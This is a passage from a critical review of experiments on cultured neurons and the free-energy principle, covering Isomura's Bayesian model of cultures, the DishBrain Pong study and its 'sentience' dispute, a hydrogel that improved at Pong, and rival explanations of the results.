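Here *o* is the pattern of pulses, *W* is the strength of the connections, *h* is a firing threshold and *x* is the response. The function sig maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

From this equation they worked backwards to a cost function, a quantity that falls whenever the activity follows the equation. For long recordings, it has the same mathematical form as the free energy of a model with two independent on-off sources. Each part of the network then has a counterpart in the model:

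| In the network | In the Bayesian model |
|---|---|
| Response of the neurons that prefer a source | Probability that the source is on now |
| Strength of a connection | Learned link between a source and an electrode's pulses |
| Firing threshold | Probability that the source is on, before any pulse arrives |

The same cost function also determines how the connections should change. For the excitatory ones the rule is

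Δ*W* ∝ ⟨*xo*⟩ − ⟨*x*⟩ sig(*W*),

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. The first term is Hebb's rule, and the second holds the growth back. The two balance when sig(*W*) equals ⟨*xo*⟩/⟨*x*⟩, which is the share of the response that coincided with a pulse at that electrode.

One example is a neuron that responds whenever source A is on and never otherwise. Source B is also on for half of that time, and every electrode then sends a pulse. When B is off, each A electrode sends a pulse with probability 0.75 and each B electrode with probability 0.25. The neuron's connections should therefore settle at 0.875 for A electrodes and 0.625 for B electrodes. These are the true probabilities of a pulse when source A is on, so the connections store information about the sources outside the dish.

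### Predicting the later sessions

Isomura and colleagues estimated each culture's thresholds and initial connections from its first 10 sessions. They then ran the rule forward through sessions 11 to 100, supplying the pulses but no further recordings. The predicted connections stayed within 4% of those they later estimated from the recordings, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in session 100. They did this for 30 experiments on 21 cultures. Seven were new, and the other 23 came from the 2015 recordings.

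These figures are less impressive than they look. The 4% is a squared error divided by the squared size of the connection values, which all lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, a network that responded equally to both sources would differ from a perfect separator by only about 5%. The pulses also drive much of the response in any culture, trained or not, and the model was given the pulses. The prediction was not completely blind either, because the researchers used averages over all 100 sessions to decide which electrodes responded more strongly to which source. The most useful comparison would be with a forecast that nothing changes after session 10.

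The team also tested the link between the firing threshold and the prior probability that a source is on. In simulations, setting this probability to 0.8 or 0.2, when the true value was 0.5, impaired the separation of the sources. If the threshold encodes the same quantity in living cells, making them more or less excitable should also impair separation. Bicuculline, which blocks inhibition, raised the average response from 3.0 to 3.7 spikes per trial, and diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, lowered it to 2.3. Preferences for one source increased significantly less under either drug, in six cultures given bicuculline and seven given diazepam. This result agrees with the theory, but most accounts of learning in neural networks would also predict impaired learning when a drug upsets the balance between excitation and inhibition.

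### Whether the principle can be wrong

Isomura and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection: the free-energy principle can arguably describe any data. They cite the complete class theorem, which implies that any system that minimises a cost function under uncertainty can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference. In their own method, once the simple network fits the recordings, the cost function and its match with free energy follow by algebra, so the method assigns a Bayesian model to any culture that fits, whether or not the culture has learned anything.

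*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) addresses the objection by distinguishing a principle from a theory. A principle is a set of consistent mathematical statements, which no experiment can refute. A theory ties such statements to things we can observe, so experiments can show it to be wrong.

Supporters of the principle mostly agree that researchers make a falsifiable claim only once they commit to a specific generative model. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares the principle to that of least action in physics, which does not tell anyone how to throw a ball but can be used to simulate a particular throw. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) rejects the comparison because physicists who apply least action make an empirical claim about how real systems move. It offers Noether's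 theorem as a closer match, since that theorem connects symmetries with conservation laws purely mathematically.

Isomura and colleagues reply that describing data is easy but predicting unseen data is a real test. They are right, because the connections could have changed differently from what their model predicted. The model derives activity and plasticity from the same cost function, so once they had fitted the activity, they had no freedom left to choose a plasticity rule.

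The test, however, supported a specific rule, Hebbian learning with a brake, in a specific simple network. A neuroscientist could accept both without invoking free energy. The principle deserves credit for leading to the rule, and the simplest Hebbian alternative had already failed on the 2015 data. Stronger support would require the principle to outperform a serious alternative that predicts different connections from the same 10 sessions. Distinguishing the wider theory from its alternatives has also proved difficult. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) notes that some researchers still find the predictions of active inference too similar to those of other theories to count as falsifiable, though others have recently tried to tell them apart.

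### Prediction in newer experiments

Other laboratories have looked for prediction in cultures without fitting a Bayesian model. In *Prediction in cultured cortical neural networks*, Lamberti, Tripathi and colleagues (2023) asked whether randomly connected networks can predict their stimulation and how this relates to memory. According to Yaron and colleagues, stimulating one spot left better long-term memory traces than stimulating the whole network, and also improved prediction. A follow-up in 2024 found that NMDA receptors were crucial for stabilising the traces.

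A second approach is to break a pattern and see whether the culture responds. Zhang, Yaron and colleagues (2025), in *Deviance detection and regularity sensitivity in dissociated neuronal cultures*, sent a pulse every half second, nine times out of ten to one site and otherwise to another. The rare pulse produced a stronger response across the network, but habituation to the frequent pulse would produce the same difference. The researchers therefore added a control that spread the pulses evenly over ten sites, so that each site was pulsed just as rarely but none stood out. The same pulse still produced a larger response when it interrupted a regular pattern than it did in the control. This difference disappeared when they blocked NMDA receptors.

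The cultures were also sensitive to the order of the pulses. At 19.5% of recording sites, responses to the frequent pulses were stronger when the rare pulse came at random than when it came on a fixed schedule. Another 5.3% of sites showed the opposite. The average difference was small, about 0.05 standard deviations.

One result counts against reading these responses as failed predictions. If a culture predicts a pulse, omitting it should also produce a response, as studies of human brains have reported. Zhang and colleagues found no such response at any interval they tested. Two simpler effects may be enough to explain the responses. Yaron and colleagues describe simulations by Kern and Chao in which neurons became harder to excite after firing and synapses weakened with use. Together, these effects made the network respond more to rare pulses, and neither requires the network to predict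 the next pulse.

*Emergence of Deviance Detection in Cortical Cultures* (Zhang, Yaron and colleagues, 2026) examined another explanation based on fatigue. Pulses at the nine other control sites might wear out the same neurons that respond to the test pulse, which would make the control response too small. The overlap was large, since 94% of the recording channels with a late response to the test pulse also responded to at least one other control site, whereas only 18% responded to the frequent site in the original sequence. But in the channels that responded to no other control site, the rare pulse still had the larger effect in all seven cultures. Activity too weak to detect could still contribute to the difference.

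The same study followed those cultures from day 10 to day 30. The stronger response to rare pulses appeared around day 15, when pulses first began to trigger activity across the whole network. In a separate comparison, six cultures that had received the test sequences five times while young did no better at maturity than six that had not. A comparison this small could miss a modest benefit, but the effect evidently develops without weeks of repeated exposure to the patterns.

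## The Pong experiment with predictable and unpredictable feedback

Isomura's cultures could adapt to their input but could not change it. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues let cultures change their input by playing Pong on a system called DishBrain. A culture that missed the ball received random pulses, and one that hit it received a short, regular burst. If cultures avoid unpredictable input, as the free-energy principle predicts, they should hit the ball more often over time. Kagan works at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, and Friston was a co-author.

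### Feedback after hits and misses

Each session lasted 20 minutes and consisted of many rallies. In each rally, the ball bounced around the playing area at a fixed speed until it got past the paddle. During play, the eight stimulating electrodes signalled the ball's position relative to the paddle with 75-millivolt pulses.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, again at 75 millivolts. The position signal then resumed and the rally went on. When the paddle missed, the rally ended and the culture received 150-millivolt pulses at 5 per second for four seconds. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) specifies that these pulses came at random times and on randomly chosen electrodes. Stimulation then paused for about four seconds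 before the ball set off again in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues chose a higher voltage for the feedback after a miss because it should make neurons fire whatever state they are in, and so disrupt the culture more. This feedback also differed from the feedback after a hit in rate, duration and predictability.

The feedback for misses also took up far more of the session than the feedback for hits. A culture played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes. Each miss brought eight seconds of random pulses and pause, which adds up to about nine minutes. The 50 or so hits brought only five or six seconds of regular stimulation in total.

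Of the 1,024 recording electrodes, 626 lay in the sensory area around the stimulating electrodes. The rest formed four motor patches, two for each direction of the paddle. Splitting each motor region into two patches made it less likely that current or activity spreading from a sensory electrode would move the paddle towards the ball without any learning.

Kagan and colleagues arrived at this layout through three pilot studies. In one, a program chose a layout for each rally and increasingly chose those that had returned more balls. They adopted the layout it chose most often. The decoder's design therefore depended partly on optimising a score, although the cells never received that score. This cannot explain improvement during a session, because every culture and control used the same fixed layout. But the same pilot used the unreliable method of ignoring stimulation pulses, so the program's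 choices may partly reflect electrical interference.

Rallies also became longer from the early pilots to the last one. Kagan and colleagues attribute this to the position signal, which carried more information with each pilot. However, they also changed the motor layout and the handling of stimulation pulses between pilots, and either change could have affected the scores.

### How much the cultures improved

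The main comparison covered 399 sessions, 101 with nine mouse cultures and 138 with eleven human ones. There were three kinds of control:

- 80 sessions on six chips that held only nutrient fluid
- 42 rest sessions, in which living cultures moved the paddle but received no stimulation
- 38 simulated sessions, in which random noise moved the paddle

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen. Their main measure was rally length, the average number of hits before a miss. They also counted aces, in which the paddle missed the first ball, and long rallies.

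Rally length increased significantly in the mouse and human cultures but in none of the controls. In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than all three control groups. The article presents these results mainly as significance tests, which do not show how large the improvement was. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) gives averages for a larger set of sessions on the same system, 174 with human cultures and 110 with mouse cultures, and defines a long rally as three or more hits.

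| | Human, first 5 min | Human, last 15 min | Mouse, first 5 min | Mouse, last 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Aces | 54.4% | 49.3% | 53.3% | 50.2% |
| Long rallies | 4.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% | 12.0% |

The human cultures gained 0.20 hits per rally, or one extra hit every five rallies, and the mouse cultures gained one every seven. Since each rally ends with one miss, the human cultures' initial 0.65 hits per rally means they hit 0.65 of every 1.65 balls, or 39%. By the same calculation, they improved to 46%, and the mouse cultures improved from 42% to 46%. Over the last fifteen minutes, that amounts to about ten more hits for a human culture and seven for a mouse culture. Both still missed more than half the balls, and about half of their rallies still ended without a hit.

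Some of the human cultures' improvement only made up for a poor start. In the first five minutes they played worse than the mouse cultures, random noise and the chips with no cells. In the 2024 study, game-playing programs that had barely begun to train scored about 0.71 hits per rally over the same period. By that measure, nearly a third of the human cultures' gain only brought them up to the level of barely trained programs. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the low start might reflect poor initial control or a kind of exploration. A temporary reaction to stimulation suddenly starting could produce the same pattern.

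The other two measures separate the cultures from the controls less clearly. Even late in the session, the mouse cultures had no fewer aces than the chips that held only fluid. According to the article's main text, the human cultures had significantly more long rallies than the random-noise controls but not than the fluid-only chips or the resting cultures. (The caption of the accompanying graph gives the human cultures an advantage over all three.)

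Kagan and colleagues reported that human cultures slightly outperformed mouse cultures at the end of the session. They called this the first preliminary evidence from such a test that human neurons process information better than rodent neurons. The difference disappeared in the larger set of sessions, where human cultures averaged 0.854 hits per rally and mouse cultures averaged 0.852, with slightly more long rallies in the mouse cultures.

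More paddle movement does not seem to explain the improvement. The paddle driven by random noise moved more than any other but performed no better than the other controls, and sessions with more paddle movement did not have longer rallies. The cultures also did not improve by keeping the paddle in one corner, where it would hit some balls repeatedly and miss all the others. Sessions with a higher share of long rallies tended to have fewer aces, whereas keeping the paddle in a corner could raise both. Chips covered with kidney cells, which do not fire, showed no improvement.

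### Many sessions from few cultures

In the significance tests for rally length, the *t* statistic (the average improvement divided by its standard error) was 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. If every session were independent, chance would produce values this large less than once in ten million experiments.

But the 101 mouse sessions came from nine cultures, which played about eleven sessions each. If one culture happens to improve easily, all its sessions will tend to show improvement, and the eleventh session will add little to the first ten. A standard formula gives the number of independent sessions that would carry the same information:

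*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where *n* is the number of sessions, *m* is the number per culture and ρ is the correlation between the improvements in two sessions of the same culture. If ρ is 0, all 101 sessions count. If it is 1, only the nine cultures do.

Kagan and colleagues do not report ρ, but we can estimate how large it would have to be to make each result insignificant. The mouse cultures' gain in rally length would stay significant at the 5% level until ρ reached roughly 0.7, and the human cultures' gain would stay significant even if ρ were 1. The improvement in rally length during a session is therefore probably not a result of counting sessions from the same culture separately. The mouse cultures' drop in aces (*t* = 2.67), however, would become insignificant at a ρ of only about 0.08. Kagan and colleagues have published the raw data, so other researchers can repeat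 the analysis with the culture as the unit.

The experimenters did not assign cultures to conditions at random, and they knew which condition they were running. They argued that computer control prevented their own bias from affecting the experiment, and they hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis. But computer control does not make the cultures equally healthy, and a condition that received healthier cultures would look better. Cultures that fired more had longer rallies, as did cultures whose activity was more evenly spread. When the two motor regions differed too much in activity, the culture never did better than the controls.

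This problem affects comparisons between groups more than comparisons within a session, because each session is its own baseline. It also matters more when the groups are small, as with the simulated controls, which came from only three random seeds.

### Taking the feedback away

Kagan and colleagues then ran 486 sessions to find out whether the cultures needed the feedback. Cultures played three sessions a day for three days, under one of these conditions:

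| Condition | Cultures | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | 27 | Regular burst | Random pulses, then a restart in a random direction |
| Silent | 17 | No burst | No pulses for the same length of time, then a restart in a random direction |
| No-feedback | 15 | No burst | The ball bounces off the wall behind the paddle and play continues |

In all three conditions, the culture received the position signal during play. Some of the human cells were grown by a faster method that produces mostly excitatory neurons. To allow for differences between cultures, Kagan and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage increase over matched rest sessions.

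Only the Stimulus cultures improved significantly during a session. All three groups started with similar rally lengths. In the last fifteen minutes, the Stimulus cultures had longer rallies than both other groups, and the Silent cultures had longer rallies than the No-feedback cultures, by a smaller margin. The position signal was therefore not enough to produce the improvement. Neither was stimulation itself, since the No-feedback cultures received pulses throughout the game.

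The results for long rallies were more mixed. In the first five minutes, the Stimulus cultures had significantly fewer long rallies than both other groups, but later they had significantly more than the No-feedback cultures. As with the human cultures in the main comparison, a poor start accounts for some of the improvement.

Kagan and colleagues attribute the order of the three groups to how unpredictable the consequences of a miss were. In the Stimulus condition, a miss led to random pulses and a random restart. In the Silent condition it led only to a random restart, and in the No-feedback condition the ball continued on a course set by its starting direction. They argue that the cultures learned to avoid misses more when misses produced more uncertainty. This fits the free-energy account, whereas under stimulation avoidance the silence after a miss should have encouraged the Silent cultures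 to miss.

The evidence from the Silent condition is weak, however, because those cultures did better than the No-feedback group but did not improve significantly over the session. The two groups also played different games. After a miss, a Silent culture faced a new ball from a random direction, while a No-feedback culture faced the same ball rebounding from the wall. Some paths are easier to intercept than others, so even cultures that learned nothing might score differently in the two games.

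Kagan and colleagues describe the No-feedback condition as an open loop, but moving the paddle would still have changed the position signal if that signal worked as it did in the main experiment. The condition removed any special consequence of a hit or a miss. The comparison is therefore evidence that those consequences mattered, but it doesn't show which of their features were important.

### No improvement from day to day

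The cultures did not improve over the three days. Kagan and colleagues write that the cultures seemed to relearn the task in every session, and suggest that this is expected of cells from the cortex, which is not specialised for long-term memory.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with Isomura's experiments, in which cultures of rat cortex kept some of their learning overnight. The Pong cultures may have needed more training, or the change during a session may have been temporary, such as a brief shift in how easily the neurons fire. Testing the same culture again after ten minutes, an hour and a day would show how quickly the improvement disappears.

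The lack of lasting improvement also limits how much the cultures can improve at all. In the earlier experiments with stimulation that stopped, a culture had hours of training to approach the desired response. A Pong culture that starts over each time has 20 minutes, nearly half of which passes between balls.

### Changes in the cells' activity

In the recordings, firing in the sensory area was more closely correlated with firing in both motor regions during play than at rest. The motor regions were also more often active one at a time during play, which a culture needs to move the paddle in a particular direction. The correlation between the two motor regions fell during the first five minutes and then levelled off. That fits the timing of the improvement, but the trend was slight, with time explaining only 1.3% of the variation in the correlation.

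Kagan and colleagues also measured plasticity by calculating the centre of activity, the average position of the electrodes weighted by the number of spikes at each. This centre moved further from its resting position during play than during rest sessions, and they conclude that playing increased plasticity. However, the cultures received pulses during play but not during rest. Pulses in the sensory area make neurons there fire, which shifts the centre immediately, even if no connection has changed. Comparing rest sessions before and after play would have been a better test of lasting change.

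Their most ambitious measurement was meant to connect the results with free energy. Nobody can read a culture's surprise directly, so they used the entropy of its activity as a stand-in. They divided the electrodes into 18 clusters of 50, estimated the probability *p* that a spike occurred in a given time bin, and calculated

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy is 0 if a spike never occurs or always occurs, and is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability of a spike, *p*, is 0.5. As the researchers had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses that followed a miss.

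This measure is only loosely related to surprise, because Kagan and colleagues measured the variability of the culture's output, whereas surprise concerns its input. The formula also ignores the order of the spikes, so a cluster that fires in every second time bin has the maximum entropy of 1 bit even though its activity is perfectly predictable.

Results from the Silent condition conflict with the idea that cultures learn to avoid high entropy in their own activity. These cultures received no pulses after a miss, yet their entropy, adjusted for the number of spikes, rose even higher than that of the Stimulus cultures. If the idea were right, silence should have trained them better than random pulses did, but it trained them worse.

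The adjustment itself may have caused the rise, because dividing entropy by the amount of firing gives quieter tissue a higher value. When the firing probability *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.08 bits, but entropy divided by *p* rises from 4.7 to 8.1. A culture that falls quiet when stimulation stops will show a jump in adjusted entropy whether or not anything surprised it. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that a culture's internal entropy need not follow the entropy of its input, and call these results supportive but not conclusive.

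Khajehnejad and colleagues wrote a program that plays Pong by active inference. A version that learned from its last seven steps improved about as much as the human cultures, while a version limited to three steps did not improve. One form of active inference is therefore sufficient to produce such a gain. But the program lowers an internal estimate of risk when it reaches a goal state, which the researchers define as receiving a positive reward from the game. The cultures received no such reward, so the program's success does not explain how they could improve without one.

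### The dispute over "sentience" and "intelligence"

The article's title states that neurons in a dish "learn and exhibit sentience", and its conclusion describes their behaviour as intelligent and sentient. The press covered the article favourably, but many scientists reacted negatively. Thirty researchers signed a letter to the journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defended the negative reaction as legitimate and questioned whether the experiment demonstrated intelligent and sentient behaviour.

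The original team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They responded to several complaints from the letter, that their terms were unsupported, that they had oversold the work to attract media attention, and that they had left out earlier research. They answered that the terms were technical and meant to be "deflationary", or less grand than they sound. They use "sentience" to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a special meaning like those of "surprise" and "belief" in writing on the free-energy principle.

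The 2022 article states this definition explicitly, but the definition is very broad. A thermostat that learns a household's routine would meet it, because the thermostat responds to its sensors through an internal process that adapts. Isomura's cultures would also qualify, although they had no task. Calling the Pong cultures sentient in this sense adds nothing to the claim that they learned. Sentience usually means the capacity to feel, and the experiment's measurements provide no evidence of whether the cultures can feel.

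A technical definition also prevents misunderstanding only among readers who see it, and most people who heard of the experiment saw the word "sentience" in a title or a news story. Kagan and colleagues reply that they briefed experienced science reporters and made no claims about medical treatments, and they report that less than 9% of the public response was negative. But a favourable response does not show that readers understood the term, because a reader who took "sentience" literally might well have responded favourably too.

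They defend their use of "intelligence" by citing a survey that found at least 71 definitions of the word, and their usage fits many of them. But with so many definitions, almost any system that adapts will fit some of them.

Kagan and colleagues accepted that their introduction had left out earlier research identified in the letter, and gave lack of space as the reason. The omission matters because they presented the 2022 article as the first to establish goal-directed behaviour in a dish. Monash University repeated the claim to the press in *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. Yet Shahaf and Marom had trained cultures to produce a chosen response in 2001. Kagan and colleagues also cite a 2008 article by Bakkum, Chao and Potter whose title refers to an embodied cortical network in a "goal-directed learning task". DishBrain's more defensible claims to novelty are its fast, detailed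 closed loop and its use of human cells alongside mouse cells.

Some outside scientists accepted the experiment but not the language used to describe it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh called the work robust and interesting but unsurprising, since neurons in the brain also change their firing in response to input and feedback. She described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

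Both sides agreed that the field needs clearer terms, and Kagan and colleagues proposed that articles include glossaries. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* cites the Pong article and the reply as examples of using "sentience" to mean mere responsiveness. It notes that other writers use the word for experiences that feel good or bad, and avoids it because readers easily confuse the two meanings.

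## A gel that improved at Pong and other explanations of the result

In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected a polyacrylamide gel (a mesh of polymer chains soaked in salty water) to a game of Pong modelled on the DishBrain experiment. The gel has no cells and received no feedback for hits or misses, yet its rallies grew longer over the first half-hour. A score can therefore rise even when nothing in the system responds to the score, which raises the question of what produced the rise in the cultures.

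### How the gel stores past stimulation

When electrodes apply a voltage across part of the gel, ions drift towards that part and drag water with them. Strong and colleagues describe the flow of ions as

*J* = (*D*/*RT*) × d*u*/d*x*,

where *J* is the flow, *D* is how easily the ions diffuse, *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature and d*u*/d*x* is how steeply the ions' energy changes with position. The applied field pulls ions in, while the growing concentration and charge push them back. The concentration part of the energy is *RT* ln(*m*₂/*m*₁), where *m*₂/*m*₁ is the ratio by which the concentration has risen. At 22 °C, doubling the local concentration therefore costs about 1.7 kilojoules per mole, and doubling it again costs the same. The flow slows and eventually stops.

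Once the voltage is off, the ions spread out much more slowly than they gathered, so their distribution records where the voltage has been. The researchers could read this record with a small sensing current, because regions with more ions conduct better. In a bench test, the current was 0.8 milliamps at rest. When they applied 20 volts nearby, it rose immediately to 2 milliamps and then slowly to 2.4. It fell back to 0.8 when they switched the voltage off, but when they switched it on again, the current jumped straight to 2.4 and continued to rise.

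The free energy that falls as the ions move is thermodynamic free energy, measured in joules. Variational free energy is a different quantity, and calculating it requires a generative model. Strong and colleagues draw a parallel between the two and leave a proper comparison to future work. The shared name is a weak reason to expect much from that comparison, since thermodynamic free energy also falls when salt dissolves in water.

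### How the gel played

The software divided the court into six regions and assigned each one a pair of stimulating electrodes. While the ball was in a region, that region's electrodes applied 20 volts to the gel. Three sensors measured the current at the top, middle and bottom. The software fitted a parabola through the three readings and put the paddle where the curve peaked. The paddle was a third as tall as the court. After a miss, the ball started again from the centre.

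Much of the gel's success probably came from this decoder. When the ball is near the top, the top electrodes apply a voltage, the nearest sensor picks it up, and the paddle moves to the top. In the bench test, this immediate pick-up added 1.2 milliamps, while the stored ions added 0.4. If the proportions were similar during the game, the paddle would have followed the ball fairly well from the start without any memory. Kagan and colleagues discarded readings taken during stimulation to remove this kind of interference, but in the gel experiment it was part of the signal.

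The decoder also tended to put the paddle where the ball most often went. When it was fed random currents in a simulation, it put the paddle at the very top or very bottom about 55% of the time, and the ball reached those parts of the wall far more often than the middle.

Strong and colleagues ran 21 gels for 3,500 seconds each but analysed only the first 2,000, because the current gradually broke the gels down. Rally length, averaged over ten-minute windows, rose from 4.3 hits to a peak of 5.1 after 29 minutes, an increase from 81% to 84% of balls hit. The hit rate rose from 50% to 60% in the middle of the court and from a low of 79% to 87% at the bottom. At the top, the paddle rarely missed at any stage.

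The gels' rallies grew 19% longer, compared with 18% for the mouse cultures and 31% for the human cultures. The scores are not comparable, because the games used different paddles and decoders. Comparing rallies from the first 838 seconds with those after 1,487 seconds gave a p-value of 0.0004, but the test pooled rallies from all the gels, so it has the same weakness as counting many sessions from a few cultures.

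### Memory without learning

Strong and colleagues ran three controls:

- With the stimulating electrodes disconnected, the gel received only the small sensing voltage.
- With the stimulation scrambled, each region of the court activated a different region's electrodes.
- With the sensors swapped, a simulation based on the recorded data moved the paddle according to the wrong readings.

Rallies were much shorter in all three, and none improved significantly. With the sensors swapped, performance got significantly worse over time, as if the accumulating ions were sending the paddle to the wrong place more and more reliably.

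The scrambled condition is the most informative. The electrodes still distinguished all six regions and the code stayed the same throughout, so these gels received complete information, although Strong and colleagues describe it as wrong. A system that adjusted to its results could have learned the new code. The Pong cultures faced a similar problem, since their encoding and decoding were arbitrary from the start. The gel could not adjust to its results because none of its stimulation depended on whether the paddle had hit the ball.

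Strong and colleagues acknowledge that the goal came from the decoder. They expect that using the same decoder for a different goal would make performance worse. If the goal were to dodge the ball, for instance, the ions would still gather where the ball had been, the paddle would still go there, and the score would fall.

This is why the article claims that the gel has memory. In Physics World's *Electro-active material 'learns' to play Pong*, Strong says that the team has shown memory and that "the next step" is to find out whether learning is occurring. The University of Reading's press release makes the stronger claim of learning in its title, *Hydrogel brain learns to play pong*.

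Even the link between memory and better play is incomplete. Strong and colleagues found that the paddle's positions became more evenly spread, like the ball's, and they take this as a sign that the gel had stored the ball's motion. But a paddle can spend the same share of its time at each height as the ball and still be in the wrong place every time the ball arrives. The current also peaked after about 19 minutes, about eight minutes before the hit rate. The researchers attribute the delay to the steps between current and score, although the paddle responds to the currents almost immediately. A better explanation may be that the paddle's position depends on the differences between the three currents, which don't necessarily peak when the currents do.

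The gel's explanation probably does not account for the Pong cultures' improvement. The gel improved with only the position signal, but the No-feedback cultures also received that signal and did not improve.

### What differed between a hit and a miss

Even if the feedback explains the result in the cultures, it is unclear which part of the feedback was responsible. Kagan and colleagues wanted the two signals to differ in predictability, but the signals also differed in voltage, rate, duration and spatial pattern.

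No condition varied predictability alone. The Silent condition comes closest, but it removed the burst after a hit as well as the random pulses after a miss. Either signal or the combination could therefore explain why the Stimulus cultures did better than the Silent ones. Khajehnejad and colleagues used the same pair of signals in their later comparison with game-playing programs, so their larger set of sessions has the same problem.

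### Four accounts of the improvement

The **free-energy minimisation** explanation is that cultures avoid missing because a miss leads to input they cannot predict. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) shows that this can work in a simulation. The program kept counts of which states led to which observations, and after 512 time steps it had learned that missing the ball led to ambiguous stimulation. It then planned its moves to avoid that stimulation, without ever receiving a reward. The simulation establishes that avoiding ambiguity is enough to produce play if the player can plan with a learned model. It does not establish whether a flat layer of cortical cells does anything equivalent to planning. The experiments by Isomura and colleagues cannot answer that question either, because their cultures had no way to act.

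**Stimulation avoidance.** If the cultures simply learned to avoid pulses, those in the Silent condition should have learned to miss, because a miss brought silence. This explanation may also fit the Stimulus condition badly. The position signal varied between 4 and 40 pulses per second, so eight seconds of continued play would bring about 176 pulses. The eight seconds after a miss brought about 20 if the random pulses came at 5 per second in total, or 160 if each of the eight electrodes delivered 5 per second. Either way, missing the ball reduced the number of pulses, and hitting it added a burst. These cultures should therefore have learned to miss too, unless the doubled voltage gave each random pulse a much larger effect.

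**The burst after a hit may strengthen the connections that led to the hit.** A hit means that the culture's recent activity moved the paddle to the right place. The burst follows immediately and makes many neurons fire at a high rate, which can strengthen connections. If it favours connections that were active a moment earlier, the culture becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. The culture plausibly receives enough stimulation for this. About 50 hits in a session, with 10 pulses in each burst, give 500 pulses per electrode, while Jimbo's tetanic protocol changed a culture's responses with 200 pulses at a single electrode.

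The burst reaches all eight electrodes, so it might strengthen useful and useless connections alike. It could favour the useful ones only if recent activity left a temporary mark on them, which modellers call an eligibility trace. Kagan and colleagues did not test for such a trace, but they suggest that the burst may stabilise connections, since high firing rates promote strengthening, and that the random pulses may disrupt connections that led to a miss. They offer this as a possible mechanism behind the free-energy account, but it could work without that account. A burst can strengthen connections because it is fast, and a strong pulse can disrupt them whether or not it was predictable.

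**Passive memory.** The medium stores its past stimulation, as the gel did, and the decoder happens to turn the stored pattern into better moves. Neurons could store past stimulation through short-lived changes in excitability. If this explained the result, all three groups should have changed in much the same way, because all three received the position signal.

The table sets these predictions against the results for rally length.

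| | Stimulus | Silent | No-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-energy minimisation | Largest gain | Smaller gain | No gain |
| Stimulation avoidance | Decline, unless the stronger pulses count for more | Decline | Little change |
| Strengthening by the burst | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Passive memory | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| **Observed change during the session** | Gain | No significant gain | No significant gain |
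| **Observed rank in the last 15 minutes** | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

Neither passive memory of the position signal nor the simple form of stimulation avoidance explains this result well. A looser version of passive memory, in which the strong pulses after a miss may have made the cells more excitable in general, is harder to rule out. Cultures that fired more did have longer rallies, which fits this explanation, but Kagan and colleagues found that average firing stayed stable throughout the session.

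Free-energy minimisation and strengthening by the burst both remain possible explanations. The burst account matches the changes during the session exactly, and it relies on a kind of plasticity that experimenters had already produced in cultures. Only the free-energy account predicts that the Silent cultures would beat the No-feedback cultures, and the evidence for that advantage is weak. On these results, the burst account is at least as good an explanation as the free-energy account, which the experiment was designed to test.

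### Why silence raised entropy more than random pulses did

The adjusted entropy of the cells' firing rose more after silence than after random pulses, yet only the cultures that received random pulses improved. Kagan and colleagues answer that learning depends on the entropy of the input, which is higher for random pulses than for silence. They argue that silence may disturb the firing without giving the same "impetus for learning". They add that active inference involves more than minimising entropy, because it also depends on the surprise expected from each action.

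The distinction is sound, but it undermines some of the team's own evidence. They counted the rise in the entropy of the firing after random pulses as support. If that entropy does not follow the unpredictability of the input, its rise is not evidence of surprise. That leaves the ranking of the inputs, which the design of the experiment fixed regardless of what the cells did.

The burst account can explain the finding. The Silent cultures received no burst after a hit, so nothing strengthened the activity that had led to the hit, no matter how disordered their firing became after a miss.

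### Experiments that would decide

The most direct test would vary only the order of the pulses after a miss, keeping their number, voltage and rate the same. One group would receive a newly shuffled sequence of, say, 20 pulses after each miss, and the other would always receive the same sequence. A culture could learn to expect the fixed sequence but not the shuffled ones. Free-energy minimisation therefore predicts a larger improvement with shuffled pulses, while the burst account predicts no difference.

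A null result would be hard to interpret. A culture misses about 69 times in a session, which may be too few repetitions to learn a sequence of 20 pulses. Until it learns the sequence, it can predict the pulses no better than a culture that receives random ones. A simpler sequence would be easier to learn but would also differ from the random one in its spatial pattern. The effect may also be small, since Zhang and colleagues' cultures responded only slightly differently to regular and random schedules, although that experiment measured immediate responses, not learning.

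Another test would swap the pulse rates, so that a hit produced slow, regular pulses and a miss produced a fast burst on a different random set of electrodes each time. The culture should still learn to hit the ball if it avoids unpredictable input, but it should learn to miss if fast bursts strengthen whatever came before them. A simpler test would keep the original rates and give one group of cultures only the burst after hits and another only the random pulses after misses, to show which signal the improvement depends on.

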